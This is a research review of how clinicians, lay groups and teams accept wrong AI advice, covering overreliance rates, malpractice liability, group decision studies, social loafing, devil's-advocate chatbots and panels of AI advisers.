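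*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in consultations with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments. They could barely distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and they found no clear differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it does not show how often physicians accepted a mistake, because a doctor who accepts a plausible assessment may write much the same note as one who reaches it independently.

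### Why do the rates differ so much?

The next table compares the experiments that allow a rate to be calculated.

| Study and participants | Share of advice that was wrong | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 30% after the first 10 cases | Wrong answers after wrong advice | 80% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced radiologists | 30% after the first 10 cases | Wrong answers after wrong advice | 54% |
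| Gaube and colleagues, other doctors | 25% | Wrong answers after wrong advice | 62% |
| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | 25% | Wrong answers after wrong advice | 50% |
| Choudhury and colleagues, mostly nurses | 52% | Wrong recommendations accepted | 50% |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts | The system's natural errors | Right answers dropped for wrong advice, out of all cases | 7% |

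The lowest rate is based on the narrowest count and the largest denominator. If, for illustration, the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 pathology images, the 28 experts would have received wrong advice 140 times, and their 38 harmful switches would be 27% of those cases. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier research in several medical specialties that found harmful switching rates of 6% to 11%. Results are much closer together when researchers count the same thing. The radiology figures, by contrast, include mistakes that the doctors would have made without any advice.

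How often clinicians follow wrong advice also depends on the type of error. In the chest X-ray study, wrong advice did the most damage in cases that involved known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. Doctors often overlook findings there themselves, so it is easy for them to accept a suggestion that misses the same thing. Researchers who plant obvious errors will get a lower rate than those who plant subtle ones, so none of these figures is a general measure of how gullible clinicians are. Frequent errors do not always make clinicians cautious either, since participants in the nurse-dominant study accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though most of the recommendations they saw were wrong.

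Clinicians with more expertise were fairly consistently less swayed by AI advice. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones in the mammography study, and radiologists did better than other doctors with chest X-rays. Rosbach and colleagues divided their participants into four bands, from under 5 to over 15 years of experience. The weight participants gave the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each band, or 0.18 from the lowest to the highest. The average was about 0.5, so even the most experienced pathologists moved considerably towards the advice.

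Knowledge of the particular task seems to protect people more than seniority or a medical degree does. The doctors treating an invented disease had no such knowledge and behaved much like lay people. Among the radiologists in the chest X-ray study, those with more years of experience made more accurate diagnoses overall, but experience did not clearly predict who would follow wrong advice. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking advice, which is usually lower for a specialist. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues also found that participants' trust in right and wrong recommendations differed less for cases they considered difficult.

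Pathologists who were more confident in the estimates they made without AI gave its advice slightly less weight. Those who were more confident in the estimates they made with it gave the advice more weight, perhaps because agreeing with the AI reassured them. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a clinician who feels sure after seeing AI advice has checked it.

### The legal risk of overruling AI

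Clinicians at work also have to consider the consequences of wrongly overruling an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported on mock-juror experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In the first, published in NEJM AI in 2025, more than 1,300 people judged a fictitious lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

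According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had detected the brain bleed, and 50.0% did when the AI had missed it too. The figures for lung cancer were 78.7% and 63.5%. Information about the AI's mistakes made the jurors more lenient. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who sided with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

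In the cases with disagreement, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, so the jurors were punishing underreliance. But in practice, a radiologist does not yet know whether an alarm is right. Overruling a false alarm brings no legal benefit, while overruling a true one makes the radiologist more likely to lose a lawsuit. Accepting a false alarm usually means ordering another scan, which has little downside for the radiologist but can be expensive and distressing for the patient. It is therefore safest for the radiologist to accept alarms even when they look wrong, and Bernstein warns that this could lead to unnecessary tests. Radiologists have less legal reason to accept a false all-clear, since half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist when the AI also missed the bleed.

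Jurors' judgments also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI feedback. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues describe a second experiment with the brain bleed case. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with AI feedback, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. This fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, although the radiologist missed the same bleed in both cases. Radiologists may therefore have a legal reason to answer before seeing the advice, as in some of the cognitive forcing designs, if they have time for two readings. AJMC (2026) points out that it is unknown whether reading twice would also reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality.

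The experiments used short scenarios, without the testimony and deliberation of a real trial. The researchers measured jurors' opinions, not doctors' behavior, so the experiments have not shown that fear of a lawsuit makes doctors accept more wrong advice. The results may also depend on the legal system. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that lay jurors in US experiments were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations, but that in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability.

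In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would reduce the legal risk of following wrong advice. They could make accepting the AI's advice even safer for doctors, unless they also protected doctors who had good reasons to overrule it.

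## Do groups catch wrong AI advice better than individuals?

Experiments give no general reason to expect groups to catch wrong AI advice better than individuals do. Hospitals hope a second person will catch a mistake that a colleague has accepted, as Adam Hart did when he refused to start the fluids in Nevada. But pairs of students flying a simulated aircraft made about as many errors as students flying alone. Online groups predicting whether defendants would reoffend accepted more wrong advice than individuals did, while groups of students solving logic puzzles seemed to accept less. The groups in these studies were lay people, students or quiz players, and none was a clinical team.

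### Two-person crews

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can check the other. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) tested whether a second crew member also protects against an automated aid's mistakes. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. In the experiment, 144 students flew four simulated flights, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. The pilot tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do.

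The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red when it was not. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could catch any error by glancing at them. In the pairs, the co-pilot watched the same gauges while solving two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

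On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no clear difference to either number. If two people's lapses were independent and either person could correct an error, pairs would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected a benefit that large, though it could have missed a small one.

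One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The co-pilots also had sums to do, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A co-pilot who noticed an error and kept quiet would therefore look the same in the results as one who never checked the gauges.

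Learning about both kinds of error beforehand helped somewhat, whether people flew alone or in pairs. Those who had this training followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect.

In 2001, Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a parallel simulation with professional pilots. The pilots made the same kinds of errors, but they all flew in two-person crews, so the simulation included no solo pilots for comparison.

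### Groups predicting reoffending

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of groups and individuals receiving AI advice. In the study, 326 online workers in the United States predicted whether real defendants from Florida had reoffended within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and number of earlier offences, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used.

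Everyone first practised alone on eight defendants and learned after each one whether the prediction was right. Then 93 people judged six more defendants alone, and 92 groups judged six in an online chatroom, where members had to agree on an answer. The researchers tried to form groups of three, but some members dropped out or stopped responding, which left 49 groups of three and 43 pairs. Participants earned 40 cents for each right answer.

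| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Accepted wrong advice (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected right advice (underreliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Predicted correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. These differences were statistically clear, but the difference in accuracy was not. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants used in the main task, so the groups' losses from accepting more wrong advice mostly offset their gains from accepting more right advice. Someone who always followed COMPAS would have been about as accurate as the groups.

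Overreliance here means any agreement with wrong advice, including agreement that would have occurred without the advice. In a pilot study, people working alone without COMPAS matched its predictions 42% of the time. No groups worked without COMPAS, so it is unclear how much of the groups' extra agreement came from its advice and how much from the way groups settle on an answer.

### The AI as tiebreaker

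Judging from the chat logs, groups seem to have come to follow COMPAS in several ways. Many discussions began with its prediction, and some consisted almost entirely of arguments for or against it. Other members worked out their own view and then cited COMPAS in support. When a group could not agree, it sometimes let COMPAS decide. In one discussion, one member thought a man charged with grand theft might reoffend, another thought he would not, and a third proposed that they "just go with the machine". Chiang and colleagues give examples of these patterns but do not count how often each occurred.

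A rough calculation shows that tiebreaking could account for most of the difference between groups and individuals. Suppose that each member judges a case as the individuals did, accepting wrong advice 53% of the time. Groups of three go with the majority, and pairs that disagree go with COMPAS. A pair then rejects wrong advice only if both members reject it, so it accepts wrong advice in

1 − 0.47² = 78% of cases

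A group of three accepts it if at least two members do, which happens in

0.53³ + 3 × 0.53² × 0.47 = 54% of cases

This averages 65% over the 43 pairs and 49 groups of three, close to the observed 68%. The same rule predicts that groups would accept right advice 77% of the time, and they accepted it 76% of the time.

If this is roughly what happened, the pairs used the COMPAS prediction on their screen to settle disagreements, and discussion did not make anyone trust COMPAS more. The calculation treats members' opinions as independent, but they were no longer independent once people started talking. Comparing the pairs with the groups of three would be a good test, because the rule predicts a large gap in overreliance between them.

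Every group member had already seen the COMPAS prediction and may have leaned towards it or reacted against it. Using that prediction to break a tie could therefore count the same advice twice, whereas the independent human tiebreaker that Berger and colleagues proposed would add a new opinion.

Groups sometimes overruled COMPAS, and when they were right to do so they were more confident than individuals, at 4.09 compared with 3.81 on a five-point scale. In one group, a member pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others agreed at once. Based on only a few conversations, Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's advice when members have weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when someone confidently disagrees. Researchers have since tested a related idea by giving groups an artificial devil's advocate.

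### More diverse groups

If groups go wrong by agreeing too easily on the AI's answer, members who think differently might help. Chiang and colleagues explored this using predictions that participants had made alone, without COMPAS, a few days earlier. They calculated how much more often each participant predicted reoffending for Black defendants than for White ones, and for defendants charged with felonies than for those charged with lesser crimes. They called these two numbers the person's cognitive style. A group counted as highly diverse if even its two most similar members had broadly opposite styles.

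The 13 highly diverse groups followed COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but were not clearly more accurate. This fits poorly with the tiebreaking explanation, because people who think differently should deadlock more often and leave more decisions to COMPAS. However, the researchers examined many differences and found only a few clear ones, including this one, and they warn against reading much into it. Pairs also meet their definition of high diversity more easily, since a pair needs only one such contrast, while in a group of three each member must contrast with both others. Group size could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of diversity.

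Diversity did not make the groups fairer by every measure. When two defendants differed only in race, the highly diverse groups tended to rate the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend, while the other groups rated the two about equally.

Groups as a whole were fairer than individuals on one measure, the gap in accuracy between Black and White defendants. Individuals judged 48% of Black defendants correctly, 14 percentage points less than for White defendants. Groups judged 57% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants correctly. Their gap was smaller even though they followed COMPAS more often, and COMPAS was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future offenders. Groups and individuals did not clearly differ on the other main measures of fairness.

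### Groups solving puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues obtained more encouraging results in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 of whom worked alone while the other 24 worked in groups of four. A simulated chatbot offered an answer and a reason for each puzzle. Its answers were right for the first nine puzzles and wrong for six of the last ten.

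Every participant first had a minute to answer privately. What happened in the next two minutes depended on the condition:

- Individuals saw the AI's answer and gave their final one.
- "AI-first" groups saw the AI's answer, discussed the puzzle for up to two minutes and gave a joint answer.
- "Group-first" groups discussed the puzzle for a minute and gave a joint answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to revise.

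AI-first groups finished with 79% of the puzzles right and group-first groups with 75%, compared with 69% for individuals and 68% for the AI alone. Neither kind of group was clearly more accurate than the AI. The paper reports six groups, but its statistics fit seven, three AI-first and four group-first. Even if there were seven groups and each of their 133 answers counted as independent evidence, the gap between groups and individuals could be due to chance.

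Groups also showed clearly less automation bias, which Natali and colleagues define narrowly as dropping a right first answer for wrong advice. But they measured the first answer differently for individuals and for each type of group. An individual's first answer was a private choice, an AI-first group's was an average of four private choices weighted by each member's confidence, and a group-first group's was the answer after discussion. A right answer that several people have reached is harder to give up than one person's guess, so groups could score better even if each member were as easily swayed as someone working alone.

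### Should the group talk before it sees the advice?

The AI-first groups' 4-point advantage amounts to only a fraction of a puzzle per group, since each puzzle is worth 5 percentage points. These groups were also ahead before any discussion or advice, when their members' combined answers were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% in the group-first groups. The AI-first groups then improved by 21 points and the group-first groups by 25.

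The group-first groups were less likely than the AI-first groups to drop a right answer for wrong advice, but more likely to keep a wrong answer when the advice was right. Natali and colleagues suggest that once a group has agreed on an answer, its members unite behind it and pay less attention to the AI, much as individuals tend to stick to a first answer. But the group-first groups had only one minute to consider the advice, while the AI-first groups had two, so they may have run out of time. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need to give both kinds of group equal time with the advice.

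The group-first condition allows a rough estimate of what discussion added. Four groups each answered 19 puzzles, giving 76 answers. If each group had combined its members' private answers, 38 would have been wrong. After a minute's discussion, 32 were wrong, and after the groups had seen the AI's advice and talked again, 19 were. Most of the improvement in these groups therefore came after the AI's answer appeared, although Natali and colleagues describe discussion with peers as the strongest aid to performance. The groups also had another minute to talk at that stage, so the AI's advice may not account for all of the later improvement.

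### When two AI systems agree

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied nine teams in two quiz tournaments. The 23 players averaged about three years of competitive experience. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team could keep its answer, switch to one of the AI answers or give a new one.

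The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Picking one of the two AI systems at random would have given the right answer 59% of the time. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

The 1.7% counts only cases where the team was right to begin with. In about half of all decisions, the team had no answer or little confidence in the one it had. It then took an AI's answer 96% of the time, and that answer was right in 73% of these cases. This means that teams accepted a wrong AI answer when they had no firm answer of their own in roughly 13 of every 100 decisions. These cases make up most of the teams' final errors. Accepting the advice was usually sensible, since a guess would probably have done worse, but the teams missed many of the AI's mistakes.

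Agreement between the AI systems influenced players more than the systems' explanations or confidence scores. An experienced quiz player watched recordings of the games and noted why teams changed their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AI systems in 55% of these decisions, explanations in 4% and confidence scores in 2%. Agreement could also keep a team from correcting its own mistake. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

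Following two advisers who agree can be very reasonable, depending on the kind of question. Suppose two systems are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, so both are right on 36% of questions. On yes-or-no questions, both are wrong 16% of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 69% chance of being right. On questions with ten equally tempting wrong answers, they choose the same wrong one only 1.6% of the time, so an answer they agree on has about a 96% chance of being right.

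AI systems often make the same mistakes. The 16 systems in the tournaments drew on a small set of language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so two advisers with different nicknames could make the same errors. A team that treats their agreement as independent confirmation will then be too confident in the answer.

The tournaments had no players working alone with the same AI systems, so they cannot show whether teams resisted wrong advice better than individuals would have. The questions on which both systems gave the same wrong answer may also have been the ones most likely to mislead people. Unlike the online groups, the teams had players who knew the game well and saw over several rounds which systems to trust. On the hardest questions where the two systems disagreed, the teams chose the system that was right 27% of the time early on and 75% later.

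### Can anyone show that the advice is wrong?

Research on groups without AI may explain why the puzzle and reoffending results differ, although neither experiment tested this explanation. In the 1980s, the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues distinguished "intellective" tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from "judgmental" tasks, which do not. Most logic puzzles are intellective. A member who works out the rule behind a row of numbers can show it to the others, who will usually recognise that it is right even if they could not have found it themselves. For this to work, the group needs enough information and a shared idea of what counts as a solution. The member with the answer needs the ability, time and motivation to explain it, and the others have to understand it well enough to see that it is right.

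Nobody can prove that a defendant will not reoffend. One group member can argue that a juvenile offence should count for little, and another can reply that two offences are a pattern, but the group cannot check who is right. It may then go with the majority, the most confident member or the AI.

The difference matters most when few people see through the advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three members has a 30% chance of spotting that the AI is wrong. If one member can convince the others, the group rejects the advice in

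1 − 0.7³ = 66% of cases

If it goes with the majority, at least two members must spot the error, and the group rejects the advice in

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 22% of cases

The group would therefore catch more than twice as many errors as a person working alone if the task were a puzzle, but fewer if it were a forecast, even without using the AI as a tiebreaker.

Quiz questions probably fall in between. A player who remembers a fact cannot always prove it, but can often point to a clue that rules out another answer. In one game, the team and one of its AI systems had the same wrong answer, and the other system had a different one. The players noticed that the second system's explanation cited the wording of the question, and correctly switched to its answer. The evaluators in the study by Lane and colleagues, who worked alone, were also harder to sway on facts they could check.

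Still, the puzzle and reoffending studies differed in several other ways that could explain the results. The students met in person in groups of four and answered privately before seeing any advice. The online workers were strangers in a chatroom, often with only one partner, and saw the COMPAS prediction from the start. One study measured agreement with wrong advice, while the other measured right answers that people abandoned. A proper test would give the same groups both kinds of task, with an AI that is equally accurate on each, and include a comparison group of people working alone.

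The student aircrews are the clearest evidence that groups can follow wrong advice even when a member could prove it wrong. Either crew member could have shown that the aid was wrong by pointing to a gauge, yet pairs followed about as many wrong instructions as people flying alone. Everyone in a group solving a puzzle has a reason to work on the answer, but a crew with a tracking task and a page of sums may have no reason to look at the gauge until the aid refers to it. Even when someone looks, the others may not accept what that person saw, as Hart found with the charge nurse in Nevada.

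## What makes a group examine AI advice more closely, or less?

Adding people to a group makes it examine AI advice more closely if they form their own opinions and if one person's objection makes the others recheck the advice. This effect is weaker when everyone starts from the same point, such as the AI's answer on their screens, or when people assume that the AI or a colleague has already done the checking. Researchers have tried to prompt more scrutiny with artificial devil's advocates, second opinions and panels of AI advisers, but the gains in accuracy have been small and uneven. The experiments on conversation and devil's advocates tested lay groups. Most of the others tested individuals, and none of the experiments tested clinical teams.

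### Three people and one wrong recommendation

In the online study of reoffending, individuals accepted wrong advice 53% of the time. If three such people judge independently and go with the majority, they accept it 54% of the time, so the two extra people make almost no difference. But if one objection is enough to stop the recommendation, the group accepts it only when all three members do, in

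0.53³ = 15% of cases

Letting any member veto the AI would make groups less accurate than deciding by majority. Individuals in the same study also rejected correct advice 37% of the time, so at least one member of a group of three would reject it in 1 − 0.63³ = 75% of cases. COMPAS, the risk tool in that study, was right about 57% of the defendants, so groups with a veto would decide correctly about 51% of the time, compared with 59% by majority. An objection is more useful if it prompts the others to re-examine the evidence than if it decides the outcome. Some members may be reluctant to object, such as a junior nurse in an intensive care unit.

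The 15% figure assumes that the three people judge the advice independently. If they all see the AI's answer before they have thought about the case, they may notice the same supporting facts and overlook the same problem. Suppose they accept or reject the advice together in half of the cases and judge it independently in the other half. All three then accept wrong advice in 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 34% of cases. If they always respond together, the figure is 53%, the same as for one person.

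Cases also differ in difficulty, and very different mixes of easy and hard cases can produce the same 53% average. The table compares two invented mixes with the simple calculation.

| How often one person accepts wrong advice | Majority accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|
| 53% in every case | 54% | 15% |
| 95% in 40 of 100 cases, 25% in the other 60 | 49% | 35% |
| 75% in two thirds of cases, 9% in the rest | 57% | 28% |

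A group that decides by majority is even more likely than one person to do what most people would do on a particular case. In the second row, acceptance rises from 95% to 99% on the hard cases and falls from 25% to 16% on the easy ones. Adding people with the same training therefore helps least with errors that nearly everyone misses, such as those involving X-ray findings behind the heart, which doctors often overlook.

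Members of real groups can also stop thinking independently during the discussion. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) suggest that some members treat the AI's recommendation as a reference point, while others follow the crowd or want to avoid conflict. Having members answer privately first addresses the AI's influence as a reference point, but does little to stop them from following the crowd or avoiding conflict.

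### Less effort when others share the work

Social loafing makes extra team members less useful, and it may be why the student aircrews did no better in pairs. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) reviews research on when it happens in human teams. People loaf more when nobody can assess their individual work, when the task seems unimportant, when a co-worker performs well and when their contribution duplicates someone else's. Checking a reliable AI's advice almost always duplicates work the AI has already done.

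People can also become less careful when they check another person's work. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, two people inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

*Lean back or lean in?* describes a similar experiment with a robot, in which 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received images with marks where a robot had supposedly found defects. Every defect in the first 240 images was marked, but 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80 images were not. People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those 5, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

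The images were blurred except where participants moved the mouse, so the researchers could record where each person looked. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board without rushing. The students with the robot had therefore probably uncovered the defects they missed, and the researchers attribute the misses to less attentive searching. A hospital that logged how long staff spent on each scan would not notice such a lapse. However, the marks may have drawn people's eyes away from the rest of the board without reducing their motivation. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the marks and telling only some participants that their own work would be assessed.

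Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use "algorithmic loafing" to mean mindlessly following a machine's recommendations. They tested 239 people on a criminal justice task and tried to induce loafing in some of them by showing them a run of correct AI decisions. Explanations and approval by another person usually made no difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people who had seen the run of correct decisions performed poorly, while those who had only received explanations were better at overruling it. The people who performed poorly were not necessarily lazy, as they may have reasonably concluded that a system with such a record was rarely worth checking.

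*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters working with AI, includes a formal model in which a better AI can produce worse results overall, because people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves. For example, suppose an AI errs on 20% of cases and an attentive person catches half of the errors, so 10% of the final decisions are wrong. If a better AI errs on 12% of cases and nobody checks it, 12% of the final decisions are wrong.

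People may keep up their effort when they have a standard to judge the AI by. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), individuals generally made worse choices with an AI helper than alone, mainly because people trying to avoid losses put in much less effort with the AI. The only participants who did not clearly reduce their effort were trying to make gains and knew the value of the best possible choice. They could tell when a suggestion fell short of that value, which is seldom possible with a diagnosis.

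There is less evidence on loafing in groups that include an AI. Natali and colleagues cite *Super Mario Meets AI*, an experiment on team performance by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, as evidence that people lose motivation when they work with highly productive AI. A partner in a video game acts rather than advises, so the experiment is more relevant to effort than to whether people accept wrong recommendations. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks report that a chatbot did not inherently increase loafing in seven groups of four who were brainstorming and evaluating ideas. Some members left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend their own ideas. With only seven groups, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Brainstorming also gives people more reason to contribute than checking an answer does, because a second check adds nothing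 visible when the answer is correct.

### How an AI changes the conversation

An objection to AI advice can only work if group members listen to one another. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon and colleagues, July 2026), as described in Graffius's *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026), compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 teams of three undergraduates. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue in an 18-minute text chat. The AI, a small Google model with the persona "Clever Lamarr", wrote the most but added the least new information. Students teamed with the AI responded less to one another and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status than students in the all-human teams. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

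Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, points out that the teams with AI had only two people. Someone with one human partner has fewer human messages to respond to, so group size could explain part of the difference. The experiment also lacked a strong measure of decision quality, and the AI was a talkative participant instead of an adviser that could be right or wrong, so it is unknown whether these teams would have caught fewer mistakes. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same laboratory, describes a similar pattern with a GPT-4 agent, which often took charge of the discussion in a wordy, repetitive and socially detached way.

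An AI can also influence what a group talks about. Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024), in *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, gave 20 teams of three or four people a voice assistant while they worked on a difficult puzzle. The assistant gave helpful information to some teams and misleading information to others. The assistant changed what the teams discussed and how, and they adopted terms it had introduced. The same researchers report in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2026) that such effects appeared regardless of the AI's quality.

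A misleading assistant may influence a group's discussion even if nobody accepts its answer. If the assistant never mentions the clue that would reveal its mistake, the group may not discuss that clue either, which would be an omission error made by the whole group. But talking more about the AI's claims could also help the group notice that one is wrong.

### An artificial devil's advocate

If no one in a group objects, designers can add a devil's advocate to argue against a position so that the group has to examine it. The devil's advocate doesn't have to believe the argument. People who play this role are often unconvincing and may worry about how the group will treat them. Chiang and colleagues gave the role to the language model GPT-3.5 in an online experiment with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three.

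The groups again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member made a private prediction, saw a risk model's prediction, discussed the case in a chatroom and then made a final prediction, and the majority decided for the group. The researchers had left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the model's training data. Two of the eight defendants each group judged came from this excluded category. The model predicted correctly for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

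Some devil's advocates challenged the risk model's prediction, and others challenged the group's initial majority view. Each type had a non-interactive version, which posed three short questions or criticisms at the start and added nothing later. The interactive version followed the discussion and replied whenever a member argued for the position it was supposed to challenge. The table compares groups that had each version with 24 groups that had no devil's advocate.

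| Devil's advocate | Groups | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the AI, opening questions | 28 | No clear change | Perhaps lower | No clear change |
| Against the AI, interactive | 28 | No clear change | No clear change | Higher |
| Against the majority, opening questions | 23 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Against the majority, interactive | 17 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

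The one clear improvement was 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269). For yes-or-no decisions, this is at most about 7 percentage points, or half a defendant out of eight. The evidence is also weak because the researchers made 12 comparisons, across four designs and three outcomes. If these were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one such result even if no version had any effect. The improvement came mainly on defendants like those in the risk model's training data. The devil's advocate did not clearly help with the defendants the model most often got wrong.

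When a member objects because something looks wrong, the objection is a sign that the advice may be mistaken. An artificial devil's advocate objects whether the advice is right or wrong, so its objections don't indicate a mistake and can help only by making members examine the evidence more closely. This may have happened to some extent, since groups with the interactive version that challenged the AI wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate.

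A devil's advocate who challenges the majority can also end up defending wrong advice. On a yes-or-no question, if the majority has rightly rejected the AI's answer, that answer is the only one left to argue for.

Participants rated the interactive devil's advocates as more collaborative and of higher quality than those that only asked opening questions. But participants whose interactive devil's advocate challenged the AI rated their own performance lowest, although their groups were the most accurate. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than participants without a devil's advocate did (3.8 compared with 4.4 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument made people uncomfortable. Some groups began to ignore the devil's advocate when it repeated itself, and others mocked it for asking about facts that were not in the defendant's profile.

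### Second opinions

A second opinion can add information because the second adviser has judged the case separately. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested whether individuals use second opinions well. Online workers decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. Some also saw the opinion of another worker, who had judged the review without AI.

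In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and accuracy did not clearly change. With peers who usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. This trade improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than

12 / (12 + 6) ≈ 67% of the time

and this AI was right 75% of the time.

Many of the second opinions were wrong. The researchers chose peers who agreed with the AI often, about half the time or seldom, and the reported agreement rates imply that these peers judged roughly 72%, 52% and 42% of the reviews correctly. The peers who seldom agreed with the AI did worse than guessing, yet their opinions reduced reliance on it the most. When a peer disagreed with the AI, participants became less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have treated disagreement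 as a general warning about the AI.

The participants had little chance to work out who was right, because half of them finished the whole experiment in under three minutes, less than nine seconds for each review of 280 to 300 words. The results therefore come from people who were skimming. A doctor who reads the case may use a colleague's opinion more selectively.

In the second experiment, 516 people saw the same kinds of second opinion, labeled as coming from either another worker or another AI. The label made no clear difference. Participants in two of the four groups with second opinions were clearly less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's advice.

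The third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions on request. Only 34% to 39% of those who had this option used it. Overall, underreliance still rose, and neither overreliance nor accuracy clearly changed. Lu and colleagues then compared 31 people who requested opinions from high-agreement peers with similar people who did not have the option. Overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among the others, and underreliance was not clearly higher among those who asked. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

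The result is promising, but people who ask for help may be more careful in ways that matching by age, education and similar traits does not capture. Those 31 people also had only a slight sense of when they needed help, requesting an opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

### Panels of AI advisers

Adding AI advisers costs less than adding colleagues. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers with 260 people in Japan, each working alone. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each of 50 cases, they gave an initial answer, read every adviser's prediction and reasons, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

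People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The reoffending task showed no clear difference. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task. Larger panels did not consistently increase overreliance or underreliance, but agreement within the panel strongly affected both. The next table shows what people with three advisers did when the majority contradicted their first answer.

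| Task | Corrected a wrong answer: panel unanimous | Corrected a wrong answer: panel split 2–1 | Dropped a right answer: panel unanimous | Dropped a right answer: panel split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
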